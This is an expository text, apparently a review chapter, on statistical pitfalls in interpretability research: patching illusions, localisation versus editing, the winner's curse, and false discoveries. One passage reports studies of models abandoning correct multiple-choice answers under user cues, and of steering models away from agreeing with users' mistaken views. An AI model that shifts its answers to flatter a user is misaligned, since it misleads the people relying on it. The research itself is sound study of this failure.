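In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used a network with three hidden units to show how such a search can mislead. On input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so they call it dormant. The third carries x to the output.

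Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit differs by 4 between the two inputs, and this patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which never changes in normal use. Both patches produce the full effect, so a search that ranks directions by effect can't identify which one the network uses.

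In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained directions to carry the order of the two names in an IOI sentence, then tested them on separate prompts. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. The last column shows the result after removing the part of the direction that can't affect the next step of the computation.

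| Location in layer 8 | Whole activation | Trained direction | Readable part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward neurons | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching all the neurons in the feedforward block slightly strengthened the right answer, yet one direction among them appeared to carry nearly half the signal. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output. Many directions have no effect on the output because the block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions. When they replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction with an even stronger effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, and other experiments linked it to attention heads already known to carry the information.

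### The dispute over these illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, first objected to the test. Makelov and colleagues count it as a sign of an illusion if a direction loses most of its effect once its unreadable part is removed. The reply shows that the third unit of the small network, which both sides accept as genuine, fails this test. Patching with only its readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

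This result depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch along the line that this part spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1. The patch then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, and the genuine direction passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network it removes it. The test still can't separate the genuine direction from the illusory one here. The network's output reads only one direction, so the readable parts of both lie along the same line and both pass. GPT-2's feedforward blocks write to 768 dimensions, so the test can separate directions there.

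In their reply, Wu and colleagues next object that the feedforward direction hardly changed the model's answers. It made the model switch names on only 4.2 per cent of prompts, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that circuits share work among several components, so a component can matter even if intervening on it alone doesn't change the answer. The reply's own experiments support this argument. A direction trained on any single head in layer 8 scored 0 per cent, even for heads 6 and 10, which are known to carry the information about name order, while the layer's whole attention output scored about 48 per cent. A score near zero is therefore poor evidence that a component has no role. The −8 per cent for the whole feedforward activation is a better reason to doubt that this block carries the signal.

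Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and it may not work for any other fact. In the conference version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when training overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that paper and the reply by Wu and colleagues.

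The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call the effect. Wu and colleagues see these directions as facts about how networks represent information. Makelov and colleagues agree that rotating the small network's coordinates can turn the illusory direction into the faithful one, but they answer that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix a feedforward block's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. Whatever one calls the effect, it doesn't show that the feedforward block normally carries the information about name order.

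### How common the excess is

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how often a trained direction has a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. They explain the excess with a linear approximation, in which patching along d has the effect

effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the two activations and w is the gradient of the output measure. The effects of perpendicular directions then add up to the effect of the whole patch. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole patch has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The part beats the whole only because it leaves out something that pushes back. If w = (0, 1) instead, the whole patch has no effect but the halfway direction still scores 0.5, which is the dormant pathway again.

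In six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, patching directions trained with the usual DAS objective had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites (90 per cent). This was largely because the objective keeps rewarding larger effects. At the last state before the output, replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, but patching the trained directions typically had 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect, depending on the model. When the directions were instead trained to match the effect of replacing the prompt, their effect was typically within 3 per cent of it.

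Overfitting can explain at most part of the problem, because the excess usually remained when Tanyel and Ayvaz tested their directions on separate prompts. On tasks about facts such as a city's language, it appeared in 223 of the 224 cases where they had found that some direction could clearly exceed the whole. Testing on new prompts can reveal that a direction works only for its training examples, but it can't detect a direction that works through the same otherwise unused pathway on every prompt.

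Large effects from apparently unused sites were less common. At 4,300 sites, patching the trained direction had a significant effect although patching the whole activation did not, even in combination with another site. The median effect of the trained direction at these sites was only 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the prompt, and nine in ten effects were below 43 per cent. DAS therefore exaggerates effects at most sites, but it seldom makes an unused site look central. The 46.7 per cent that Makelov and colleagues found would be near the top of this range, although the two measures differ slightly.

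### A large effect and the best place to edit

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, that seems the natural place to edit it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer for ROME, a method that replaces one stored fact by changing the weights of a single feedforward layer. They compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two are also related for individual facts.

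*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly and edited each at nine layers. It measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If causal tracing, a form of activation patching, identifies the right place, edits should work better at layers where the fact has a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across all the layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

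ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Over all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the clearest links came from an artificial task that trained the model to give the right answer to a prompt noised as it is in tracing, and even there tracing added only about 3 points.

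The result held with a second model and dataset, with other tracing windows, and with zeroing activations instead of restoring them. The main tracing method still used noise to corrupt the prompt, probability to measure the effect, and a window of five layers. Each of these choices affected the results in Zhang and Nanda's comparisons. Corrupting the prompt by replacing tokens instead of adding noise might better predict how well edits work. Both models were small by current standards, and the tests used simple facts in short English prompts.

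Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing is used to find where the model carries a fact when it answers normally, while editing tests where a change can override the answer. The dormant pathways may explain how their results can differ. Makelov and colleagues proved that for any patch along a single direction in a feedforward block, some ROME-style edit gives the same block output at the patched word. In their tests, these edits changed the model's answers almost exactly as the patches did. An edit can therefore work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

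Many studies try to confirm that they have found the right component by editing it and showing that the behaviour changes. With ROME in GPT-J, this check would have succeeded at almost any layer. A successful edit supports the choice of a layer only if the same edit works less well at other layers.

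## Measuring an effect on the prompts used to choose the target

Suppose a researcher patches each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small on 50 prompts and reports the largest effect. The measurements are exact for those 50 prompts, but they only estimate the head's average effect over all prompts of that kind, which is what the researcher wants to know. Some heads' estimates will be too high and others too low. The head that ranks first is more likely to be one whose estimate is too high, so the reported effect is too large on average, a bias known as the winner's curse.

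Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, analyse it for experiments that compare several treatments and adopt the best one. If μ₁ to μₙ are the true effects and μ̂₁ to μ̂ₙ the estimates, then

average of max(μ̂₁, …, μ̂ₙ) ≥ max(μ₁, …, μₙ)

even if each estimate is right on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function. Berman and colleagues separate two errors. The winning estimate can differ from the true effect of the chosen treatment, and it can differ from the true effect of the best treatment. The gap between these errors is the regret, which is the loss from choosing the wrong treatment.

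Measuring the effect on new prompts corrects only the first error. If a researcher chooses a head on one set of prompts, the selection set, and measures its effect on a separate held-out set, the new estimate is right on average for that head, but it doesn't show whether another head matters more.

### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had a prominent dispute about this problem in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in tens of thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, and researchers usually pick out a few for closer study. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and a personality score. Noise in the two measurements should have kept them lower:

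observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

A measure's reliability is its correlation with itself when repeated. With reliabilities of 0.8 for the score and 0.7 for the voxel, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of only 0.75. Vul and colleagues asked the research teams behind 55 articles how they had chosen their voxels, and 53 replied. Of these, 28 had picked voxels because they correlated with the score, and then reported the correlation from the same data.

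Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with ten people and 10,000 voxels, using only random data. They kept the voxels whose correlation with the score was positive and significant at the 1 per cent level. With ten people, a correlation must be at least 0.7 to pass that test, so the selected voxels always appeared strongly related to the score, even though there was no real relationship.

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, describes the general error, also called double dipping. An analysis is circular if it uses the same data to select something and to test it, and the selection would affect the test result even with no true effect. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. The distortion may be small, and a paper's main claim may rest on other evidence, so they didn't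 conclude that all 57 papers were wrong.

One demonstration by Kriegeskorte and colleagues shows what happens when researchers split the data too late. People looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team selected voxels using all the data, and only then divided the data into training and test halves for a classifier. The classifier seemed to identify both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with over 90 per cent accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When the team selected voxels without the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the judgement and to about 75 per cent for the object.

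Interpretability researchers make the same mistake if they rank heads on all their prompts and then set half of those prompts aside for the test. In cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn, they have to repeat the selection each time, using only the other parts.

Circular selection can also distort comparisons with other conditions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B. They selected voxels that were more active in A than in another condition, D, and then tested whether A and B differed. At the 5 per cent level, the test found a difference in 20 of 100 simulations. Similarly, if a researcher chooses heads for their effect on IOI and then compares their effects on IOI and arithmetic, the selection inflates only the IOI effect, so the heads will look more specific to IOI than they are.

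Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the fMRI correlations were inflated, but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. Reusing the data creates a bias whose size depends on the amount of noise. Suppose a head has a true effect of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1, and a researcher reports only effects above 0.3. Any report of this head will overstate its effect more than threefold. With 100 times as many prompts, the standard error would be 0.01, and the head would almost never be reported.

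### How much of an estimate is noise

The standard error s of a component's average effect is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts and n is the number of prompts. If none of the 144 heads has any effect, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest estimate still averages about 2.6s, and the mean of the five largest is about 2.2s. With σ = 0.5 and 25 prompts, s is 0.1, so the top head typically appears to have an effect of about 0.26.

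This gets worse only slowly as the candidate pool grows. For the 348,160 feedforward neurons of Gemma 3 4B, a pool about 2,400 times the size, the largest estimate would be about 4.65s, or 1.8 times as large. Using four times as many prompts would halve s, which would more than offset that increase.

Usually some components do have an effect. Suppose the true effects vary around zero with variance τ², and the errors have variance s². The estimates then have variance τ² + s², and the share of it that is real is

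r = τ² / (τ² + s²)

If the true effects and the errors are both normally distributed, then

expected true effect = r × estimate

If the average true effect isn't zero, the correction moves the estimate towards that average instead.

A researcher can estimate r by randomly splitting the prompts in half and correlating the components' estimates between the two halves. The true effects are the same in both halves and the errors are independent, so the correlation is r for estimates based on half the prompts. For estimates based on all the prompts, the real share rises to 2r/(1 + r).

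Suppose a head ranks first on one half of the prompts, with an estimated effect of 0.40. If the halves correlate at 0.97, its expected true effect is 0.39, and a held-out test would hardly change the finding. If they correlate at 0.5, its expected true effect is 0.20, so half of the reported effect is luck.

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe the same pattern in online experiments, where the bias grows with the noise and the selection threshold and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. In the 2026 version, they simulated 10,000 experiments with normally distributed effects. The raw estimates of the selected effects were too high. A correction like the one above removed the bias on average, whatever the threshold, when it used the correct mean and variance of the true effects.

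The normality assumption often fails for circuits, because a few heads have large effects and the rest have almost none. If 140 heads have no effect, four have an effect of 1.0, and s is 0.1, then r is 0.73. The formula shrinks an estimate of 1.0 to 0.74, although that head's true effect is almost certainly 1.0. It shrinks an estimate of 0.25 only to 0.19, although that head almost certainly has no effect.

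Tweedie's formula avoids this assumption about the true effects. For normally distributed errors, it is

expected true effect = x + s² × (slope of log f at x)

where x is the estimate and f is the distribution of all the estimates. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) recommends it for large-scale problems because f is the only distribution that researchers have to estimate. With 144 heads, however, there are very few estimates near the top from which to calculate the slope, so a held-out set is simpler and safer.

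Correcting the bias by measuring an effect on half the data makes the estimate noisier. Cross-fitting selects on one half and measures on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting was best at removing the bias in the chosen treatment's estimate when the treatments were equally good or differed little, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they differed by a lot (0.8 standard deviations). With attention heads, the two halves may select different heads, in which case the average describes the selection rule and not any particular head. For tasks like IOI, researchers can usually avoid the trade-off between bias and noise by generating as many new prompts as they need with a short program.

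### Five heads whose effect held up

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested head ablation in GPT-2 small on prompts made of four random words followed by the first three again, where the correct next word is the fourth. Huang used 100 prompts to find the five heads whose ablation most reduced the log-probability of the correct word, then measured their effects on another 100.

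The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed between the two sets of prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the held-out prompts, ablating one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats (natural-log units) on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Ablating a random head lowered the log-probability by 0.029 nats on average.

A rank correlation should be close enough to the formula's r for a rough check. With r = 0.974, an effect of 0.412 on new prompts corresponds to about 0.42 on the selection prompts, so reusing them would have overstated the effect by only about 0.01. Noise alone couldn't have produced the result either: judging by the confidence interval of the held-out effect, the top five heads would have averaged at most about 0.15 nats if no head had mattered.

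The noise was low because the prompts all had the same simple form, each half contained 100 of them, and Huang ranked the heads by log-probability. Accuracy would have worked much worse, because GPT-2 small already got 99.5 per cent of the prompts right and many ablations might have changed few or no answers.

But a stable ranking doesn't show that the five heads have a special role in copying. Four of them are in the first two layers, and ablating all five also lowered the log-probability of the right answers to arithmetic questions by about 0.27 nats. The effect on copying was 0.139 nats larger, but about 8 per cent of random five-head sets showed at least as large a difference (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference fell to 0.056 nats, and about 27 per cent of random sets matched or exceeded it (p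 = 0.274).

Arithmetic is also a weak comparison, because GPT-2 small answered none of the questions correctly even without ablation. The result was clearer in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, where the difference was 0.492 nats and none of 1,000 random sets matched it.

### Layers and steering strengths

The winner's curse affects any setting that researchers choose by its results, including the layer and strength of a steering intervention. Suppose 80 combinations of layer and strength all have a true success rate of 30 per cent, and a researcher tries each on 100 questions. If the sampling errors are independent, the highest-scoring combination will appear to succeed about 41 per cent of the time. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because the combinations share the same questions and many of them are clearly worse than the best.

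In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They compared steering directions built from prompts that ask for a behaviour with directions built from answers that already show it. In the main comparison, they tried several layers and strengths and reported the best success rate on the test questions. They then repeated the comparison, choosing the settings on separate validation questions and averaging over five random splits. The table shows how much higher the success rate was with directions from prompts, read at the last token, than with directions averaged over answers.

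| Model | Settings chosen on the test questions | Settings chosen on separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.217 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 0.287 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.305 | 0.281 |

The advantage shrank by only 8 to 9 per cent. One likely reason is that both kinds of direction went through the same search, so much of the inflation cancels in the difference. The success rates themselves may be inflated by more, and Ye and colleagues warn that these rates may overstate what one setting chosen in advance would achieve. The inflation also doesn't cancel when researchers tune their own method on the test questions and compare it with published scores for other methods.

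The two halves also need to be separate. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which studied steering models away from agreeing with users' mistaken views, presented each question in two orders. It divided the questions equally between tuning and testing, and kept both orders of a question in the same half so that the test half would not contain near-copies of questions used to choose the steering strength. Even so, 12 to 15 per cent of the final test questions had also been used in tuning.

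### Errors that a random split repeats

A random split exposes only errors that differ between the two halves. A programming mistake, for example, affects every prompt in the same way.

Huang found such a mistake in an existing program for ablating heads. In GPT-2, each attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. Ablating a head requires setting its part of the vector to zero before the mixing. The program's hook, the code that changes activations during a run, zeroed that part of the vector after the mixing, so it removed a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

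Effects measured with the wrong hook correlated at only 0.057 with those measured with the correct one, and the two rankings shared none of their top five heads. The wrong ranking would probably also have been stable across the two halves, because the hook introduced the same error on every prompt.

A biased estimate can cause the same problem. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined the common practice of using a statistical model to predict how well a new policy would have worked. They simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could do better than random assignment, and the usual method still produced an estimated employment gain of around 60 per cent. They also showed that using separate data to choose the policy and to evaluate it doesn't guarantee a correct result, because the models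 fitted to the two datasets can share a bias.

Attribution patching can fail in the same way because many of its errors recur across prompts. Researchers therefore need to run the actual intervention on the held-out set.

The two halves of the prompts can also be too similar. IOI prompts usually come from a few sentence templates with different names filled in, so a random split puts the same templates in both halves. Suppose half of the variance in the heads' estimates comes from effects that hold for all templates, three eighths from effects specific to the study's templates, and one eighth from noise between prompts. The estimates from the two halves will then correlate at 0.875. A head with an estimate of 0.40 has an expected effect of 0.35 on new prompts from the same templates, but only 0.20 on new templates.

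Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used a stricter split. They studied a stage early in training when Pythia models wrongly prefer the repeated name on IOI, and looked for the heads responsible. They replaced each head's output one at a time and selected the heads whose replacement improved the result on two measures. In the standard 160-million-parameter model, 21 of 144 heads passed. Some heads will pass this test by luck, and together they will seem harmful on the prompts used to select them.

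Dahiya and Blondin then ranked these heads on a second set of prompts, fixed the list, and tested it on held-out names and templates. Replacing the heads' outputs improved the logit difference in all four models, by 0.180 to 0.804. To calculate confidence intervals, they resampled the templates first and then the prompts within them, so that many prompts from one template didn't count as independent evidence. All four intervals were above zero, but only two were above zero on a stricter measure that also compared the right name with a name that wasn't in the prompt.

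Researchers can also select components using some forms of a behaviour and test them on another. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied cues that lead a model to abandon a correct multiple-choice answer, such as a user writing "I think the answer is B". They patched in heads' outputs from the same question without the cue and counted how many changed answers went back to the correct one.

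In one model, Gemma-2-2b, seven heads restored 89 per cent of the changed answers used to select them and 80 per cent of held-out changed answers with the same kind of cue. The winner's curse probably explains some of this drop, though chance may also contribute.

In two larger models, Gupta and colleagues ranked the heads on three kinds of cue, then patched the top eight together on the fourth kind. The table shows the share of changed answers that this patching restored. Patching random sets of eight heads restored 1 to 6 per cent on average.

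| Cue left out of the selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer | 90% | 75% |
| The prompt gives the model a false earlier answer | 98% | 60% |
| An irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 81% | 69% |
| A worked example with the wrong answer | 93% | 69% |
| None (result for all four cues together) | 92% | 69% |

Leaving out a cue made little difference, with the four results averaging about 90 per cent for Llama and 68 per cent for Gemma. Each figure is based on only 32 to 40 changed answers, and some of the test questions may have appeared in the selection set with another cue. Still, this is much better evidence for a shared mechanism than a random split of all four cues, which could succeed even if each cue relied on its own heads.

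However, all four cues came with multiple-choice questions, and the heads mattered much less when the models answered freely. In Gemma-2-2b, patching the heads restored 15.6 per cent of the changed answers, compared with 1.3 to 7.1 per cent for random sets of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching them restored 4 of 56 changed answers, and the best of five random sets restored 3.

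## False discoveries when many candidates are searched

A search over many components can find some that are unrelated to the behaviour. Researchers usually guard against this with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed under a stated null hypothesis, typically that there is no effect or association. By convention, a result with p below 0.05 is significant, so a component with no real role has a 5 per cent chance of passing this test.

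Take the 348,160 neurons that Cavus and colleagues searched. If none of them had any connection with the behaviour and a researcher tested each at the 5 per cent level, about 17,400 would pass anyway:

348,160 × 0.05 = 17,408

Retesting those neurons on new prompts would still leave about 870.

### Two error rates and two corrections

Suppose researchers declare R components significant in a study, and V of those components have no real role. The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict alternative, the false discovery rate. It is the average of V/R over repetitions of the study, with V/R counted as 0 when R is 0.

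The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, m. For 348,160 neurons, the cut-off is 0.05/348,160, or about 0.00000014. An effect then has to be about 5.3 standard errors from zero instead of 2, so detecting an effect of the same size takes roughly seven times as many prompts.

Benjamini and Hochberg's rule controls the false discovery rate at a chosen level q:

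1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank i for which the p-value is at most (i/m) × q.
3. Declare the results ranked 1 to i significant.

Their example is a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. With q = 0.05, the cut-off for rank i is i × 0.05/15.

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 |
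| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 |
| 10–15 | 0.3240 or more | 0.0333–0.0500 |

Nine outcomes are significant without correction. Bonferroni applies the cut-off of 0.0033 to all of them and keeps three. Benjamini and Hochberg's rule keeps four, because rank 4 is the last to meet its cut-off. Under this rule, a result that misses its own cut-off still counts if a later rank meets its cut-off. For example, if ranks 5 to 8 all had p-values of 0.025, rank 5 would miss its cut-off but rank 8 would meet its own, so all eight would count.

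Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their rule for screening, where a second stage will check the candidates and a few false leads do little harm. A shortlist for activation patching is one such case. Bonferroni is more suitable if a single false component would invalidate the conclusion, for example when a paper names one neuron as the cause of a behaviour.

The false discovery rate describes a whole list, and the results that only just passed the cut-off are more likely to be false than the rest. In *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, Efron (2008) reanalysed a comparison of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. A gene at the cut-off was about twice as likely to be a false discovery as the average gene beyond it. Efron also estimated that about 420 genes really differed between the groups, but only 51 had strong enough evidence to report. A repeat of the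 study would probably give a list that barely overlapped with the first. Correcting for many tests therefore reduces false discoveries, but partly by missing more real components.

Both corrections also depend on which tests a researcher groups together. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tests, layer by layer, whether ablating SAE features tied to a single token has a larger effect than ablating random controls of matching size. With one family of SAEs and the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, 26 of 26 layers passed in Gemma-2-2B and 9 of 26 in Gemma-3-1B. With another family, 24 of 25 layers passed in Gemma-2-2B, and the remaining layer failed with p = 0.047. That layer would have passed if the correction had covered only those 25 layers, because the threshold for the largest p-value would have been 0.05. Its failure is consistent with a correction over both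 models' 50 layers, of which 42 passed, because the threshold for the 43rd smallest p-value would then have been 0.043.

### What is random in a fixed network

Patching the same head twice on the same pair of prompts gives the same effect both times. A p-value therefore has to refer to a source of chance other than repeating the patch, and there are several.

| What varies by chance | Null hypothesis | What a small p-value supports |
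|---|---|---|
| The prompts | The average effect is zero | The effect is not an accident of these prompts |
| The components used for comparison | The target does no more than a random component | The target matters more than most others |
| The labels on the texts | Activation is unrelated to the label | Some association exists |
| The weights of an untrained network | Training made no difference to the result | The result depends on what the network learned |

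An average effect of exactly zero is a poor null hypothesis for a test over prompts because it is almost never true. Nearly every head and neuron adds something to the residual stream, and at least a small part of it usually reaches the output.

Suppose a neuron changes the IOI logit difference by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the effect is only 0.6 standard errors from zero. With 100,000 prompts, it is 6.3 standard errors from zero and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 348,160 tests. The effect is real, but it is only 0.03 per cent of GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56.

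A researcher can instead test whether the effect exceeds a meaningful minimum, or whether it is large compared with the effects of other components. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. To find unnecessary edges in published circuits, they added random paths to each circuit, removed one of the new edges at a time and measured how much the score changed. This gave them a reference distribution of effects for edges they assumed were irrelevant. They called an original edge unnecessary if the data showed that the effect of removing it did not exceed the 90th percentile of that distribution.

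Shi and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction over the edges they tested. Because the null hypothesis is that the edge matters, the correction makes unnecessary edges harder to detect, especially in larger circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits still failed the test. About 20 per cent of the IOI edges and 50 per cent of the Greater-Than edges could be removed with little change in how well the circuit matched the model. A circuit for completing docstrings passed, although a few of its edges could also be removed without harm. The reference edges in that small model all had effects close to zero, so an edge needed only a small effect to exceed them.

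The result can also depend on which part of the model the random circuits come from. Shi and colleagues found that knocking out the docstring circuit did significantly more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. The difference was not significant when they drew the random circuits from the whole model, where random circuits can share edges with the docstring circuit.

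### Correlated components

Researchers usually measure all components on the same prompts, so an unusual set of prompts can push many estimates in the same direction. This makes the number of false positives much less predictable, although the expected number stays the same. In the extreme case where all 348,160 neurons are copies of one another, a study would have no false positives 95 per cent of the time and 348,160 the other 5 per cent, which still averages 17,408.

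Bonferroni's guarantee holds however the tests are correlated, but the correction is stricter than necessary when they are. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure controls the false discovery rate for independent tests, and Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the proof in 2001 to some kinds of dependence. Dividing the target rate q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests, extends the guarantee to every kind of dependence, but for 348,160 neurons it makes the cut-offs about 13 times stricter.

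Efron shows that the number of discoveries can depend heavily on the null distribution, the spread of results expected from candidates with no effect. In a breast cancer study of 3,226 genes in 15 patients, the test scores should have followed a standard normal curve for genes that didn't differ between the patient groups, but the scores near zero were much more spread out than that curve. Benjamini and Hochberg's rule with the standard curve gave 107 discoveries at a 10 per cent false discovery rate. Efron then fitted a normal curve to the central scores, assuming that most of them came from genes with no effect, and the rule gave no discoveries with this empirical null. In an HIV study, the central scores were less spread out than expected, and the same change raised the number of discoveries from 22 to 180.

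Correlation between genes can cause this by itself. At the level of correlation in the breast cancer data, a typical widening of the null distribution would more than double the number of no-effect genes that score below −3. Some of the patients' samples were also correlated, so the data held less independent evidence than the test assumed. Interpretability researchers make a similar mistake if they treat 200 IOI prompts from five templates as 200 independent observations. Correcting for the number of neurons doesn't fix that, because each p-value is already too small.

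An empirical null is useful for neural networks because it tests whether a component stands out from the bulk, whose effects may all be small but nonzero, rather than whether its effect is exactly zero. But the method works best when at least 90 per cent of a large pool is unimportant, and it makes the estimated false discovery rates two to three times less precise near the usual cut-off. With only 144 attention heads, the fitted curve would be quite uncertain.

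### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple comparisons found voxels in the salmon that significantly predicted the emotional situations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a version of BERT with random instead of trained weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over the words. They took the directions in which these averages varied most and correlated each one with whether the sentence was positive or negative. For some combinations of layer and direction, the correlation was significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple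 comparisons, and they don't expect these weak correlations to remain significant after such a correction.

A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so a sentence containing "terrible" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". Because this association is real, it can remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons, and more data would make it more significant. But it doesn't show that the network has learned to process sentiment.

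The paper separates these two errors. The weak correlations are estimation errors, which standard corrections can remove. The probe result is a mismatch between what the researcher measured, that sentiment is readable from the activations, and what the researcher claims, that the network computes it. To deal with that, the paper recommends running the same analysis on B randomised networks and calculating

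p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised networks and 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised networks. The layers without a significant advantage may still have learned something. For sentiment, the advantage clearly grew in the later layers.

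How researchers randomise a network determines what comparing it with the trained model can show. One test of whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in latitude and longitude. In the randomised networks, this fell to about 38 per cent by the last layer, and the trained model did clearly better. The comparison therefore shows what the trained blocks add to the information already in the embeddings.

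The number of randomised networks limits how small p can be. With 100, it can't go below 1/101, or 0.0099, which is too large for a Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers (0.0042). Under Benjamini and Hochberg's rule, at least three layers would need to reach the minimum together. A separate Bonferroni-corrected test for each of 348,160 neurons would need about seven million randomised networks. Researchers can avoid needing so many by treating the whole search as one test. They run the search on each randomised network, record the highest score, and compare these maxima with the highest score in the trained network. Twenty randomised networks are then enough to reach p = 0.048.

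Random networks are less useful as a comparison for intervention effects. A fully random network can't do IOI, so there is almost no difference between its clean and corrupted runs for a patch to restore. Heads in a trained network could easily show larger effects without having any special role. A network with a single randomised block, or a partly trained model, is a more demanding comparison. None of these comparisons can distinguish between explanations that fit equally well, such as the two interchangeable components of an OR circuit.

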